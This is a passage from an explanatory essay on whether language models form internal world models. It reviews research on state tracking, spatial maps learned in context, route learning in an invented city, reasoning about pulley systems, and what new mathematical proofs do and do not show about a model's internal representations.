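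The available evidence for models of late 2026 is behavioural. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, a set of problems about variables whose values change up to 64,000 times. It tests Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash on four kinds of change.

| Kind of change | Example | Results on long inputs |
|---|---|---|
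| Set once | x = 4 | Strong |
| Overwritten | x = 4, later x = 2 | Strong |
| Changed by its own value | x = x + 5 | Fall to chance |
| Swapped | x and y exchange values | Fall to chance |

The drop to chance came between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. If a text repeatedly overwrites x, a reader needs only the last value, but swaps don't allow this shortcut. Suppose x, y and z are 1, 2 and 3. Swapping x and y, and then y and z, gives 2, 3 and 1. A reader who missed the first swap would get both x and z wrong.

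These models may still keep a record of the variables despite the failures, since a model that handled each swap correctly 99.9 per cent of the time would get a chain of 1,000 swaps entirely right only about 37 per cent of the time. The successes are also ambiguous, because a model can solve the overwriting problems by searching for the last mention of a variable.

### Maps that go unused

A network can also represent a structure and fail to use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) arranged unrelated words on a grid or along a line, then gave models a long list of words produced by wandering between neighbours. In Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 models with 4 to 27 billion weights, the activations for neighbouring words gradually became more alike, until they reflected the layout.

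The models could usually continue the list with a valid word. They did much worse when the list was in the user's message and they had to give the next word in their reply, although their activations reflected the layout just as well. Lepori and colleagues then added examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two steps below it, and asked the models to apply it to a new case. On the four-by-four grid, the models got about 40 per cent right at best. When the prompt gave each word's coordinates instead, some got more than 75 per cent right, so these models could often work out the rule when the prompt described the layout explicitly.

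Lepori and colleagues call the internal layouts "largely inert". This is a reasonable inference from the models' answers, but they didn't test it by editing the activations. It also casts doubt on the success at continuing the list. A model could continue the list by looking up which words had followed the current one before, and the layout in its activations might result only from which words appear next to each other in the prompt. Barenholtz's objection would then apply within a single prompt.

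Four 2025 models that write out their reasoning before they answer (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5) did better on lines but very badly on grids. Both Gemini models were almost always right when the prompt gave the coordinates.

In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025) took Qwen2.5, an open model with half a billion weights, and trained it further on sentences about an invented city with 1,024 places. Each sentence gave the distance and direction from one place to another. For pairs it had not seen, the model's distances were off by 0.11 per cent. The city has more than 500,000 pairs of places but only 2,048 coordinates, so storing a map takes far less space than storing a list of answers. A nonlinear probe located new places with an average error of about 1.2 kilometres in a city 100 kilometres across, compared with 39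 kilometres before the extra training.

Xia and colleagues then trained the model on shortest routes. It found the exact shortest route between new pairs of places 84 per cent of the time, and probes could estimate its position along the way to within about 3 kilometres. But when they switched it to a different road partway through a route, its next choice of road was valid only 12 per cent of the time. They take this to mean that its representation of the road network is fragmentary.

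The shortest-path taxi networks failed in the same way, probably for the same reason, since shortest routes seldom show what lies beyond a wrong turn. Xia and colleagues did not report reading the model's position after a detour, so the model may have stopped tracking its position correctly, or it may have tracked its position but not represented the roads around it. Their result does show that a model can represent the locations of places very accurately and the routes between them poorly.

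### Pulleys

Mechanical problems test whether a model can work out how parts act on one another. In *LLM world models are mental*, Robertson and Wolff (2025) described pulley systems in the code of a drawing program and asked Claude 3 Opus and three versions of GPT-4, all now old, for each system's mechanical advantage. A system with an advantage of 2 halves the force needed to lift a weight but doubles the length of rope the user has to pull.

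The true answer was always a whole number from 1 to 5, and the models were right only 23 to 26 per cent of the time. Their estimates still rose with the true value, mainly because they followed the number of pulleys. This is a rough phenomenological rule, since more pulleys usually mean more mechanical advantage, but a pulley that only redirects the rope adds none.

In a second test, the models had to choose between a working system and the same parts scattered at random. They scored 0.8 on a measure that combines precision and recall. In a third test, the alternative was a system whose parts were connected but passed no force to the weight, and the score fell to 0.46, about what guessing would give. The models could have passed the second test by noticing which coordinates in the code lined up, since only the third depends on following the force through the rope.

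The conclusions depend on which tests are included. A conference abstract, *LLMs have "mental" models* (Robertson and Wolff, 2025), covers the first two tests and presents the results as evidence of hidden world models, although the language models' explanations treated the scattered parts as if they were connected. The longer paper adds the third test and describes the models' use of world models as brittle. Neither examines activations. Vafa, Chang and colleagues didn't examine them either when they asked three chatbots to fill in gravitational forces, so the poor answers don't establish what the chatbots represented.

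### What solving a new problem shows

In 2026 language models proved mathematical statements that had been open for decades. They can't have recalled those proofs from their training text, because nobody had written them. This is strong evidence that the models do more than retrieve stored answers.

It is much weaker evidence of what happens inside them. A program could search for a proof by generating every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and running each through a proof checker. Given unlimited time, it would find a proof of anything provable, without any internal state that corresponds to a number or a shape. No computer could finish such a search for a hard theorem, so a model that succeeds must be far better at choosing promising steps. It might do that by representing the objects in the problem, or by applying a vast number of learned rules about which steps tend to work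 with which expressions. Othello-GPT's shortcuts show that these can be hard to tell apart, and that a network may do both.

Written reasoning complicates the question further, because part of the state can then be in the text rather than in the activations. Once a model has written that some quantity is even, later steps can read this from the text. How much this helps seems to vary. When Lepori and colleagues removed the written reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on their tasks, but Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did substantially better.

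Success at new mathematics also doesn't guarantee that a model can keep track of simpler things. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash helped develop part of the mathematics in StateBench. One result shows that a certain kind of network can tell whether a string has an even number of symbols. An earlier theorem seemed to rule this out, but it assumed exact arithmetic, and the new construction relies on rounding. Yet Claude Opus 5.5 is one of the models whose accuracy fell to chance on long lists of swaps.

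A tester could learn more by dropping one condition from a theorem and asking which step of the proof now fails. A model that represents how the steps depend on the condition should find the right step, while a model that has matched the form of the argument may repeat it unchanged. To identify the internal structure, researchers would still have to find an intermediate quantity in the activations, edit it, and see whether the rest of the argument changed to match. Developers can do this with their own models, but outsiders can't see the activations of closed ones. Lepori and colleagues, for example, could only check whether Gemini 2.5 had worked out the layout of the words by asking it.
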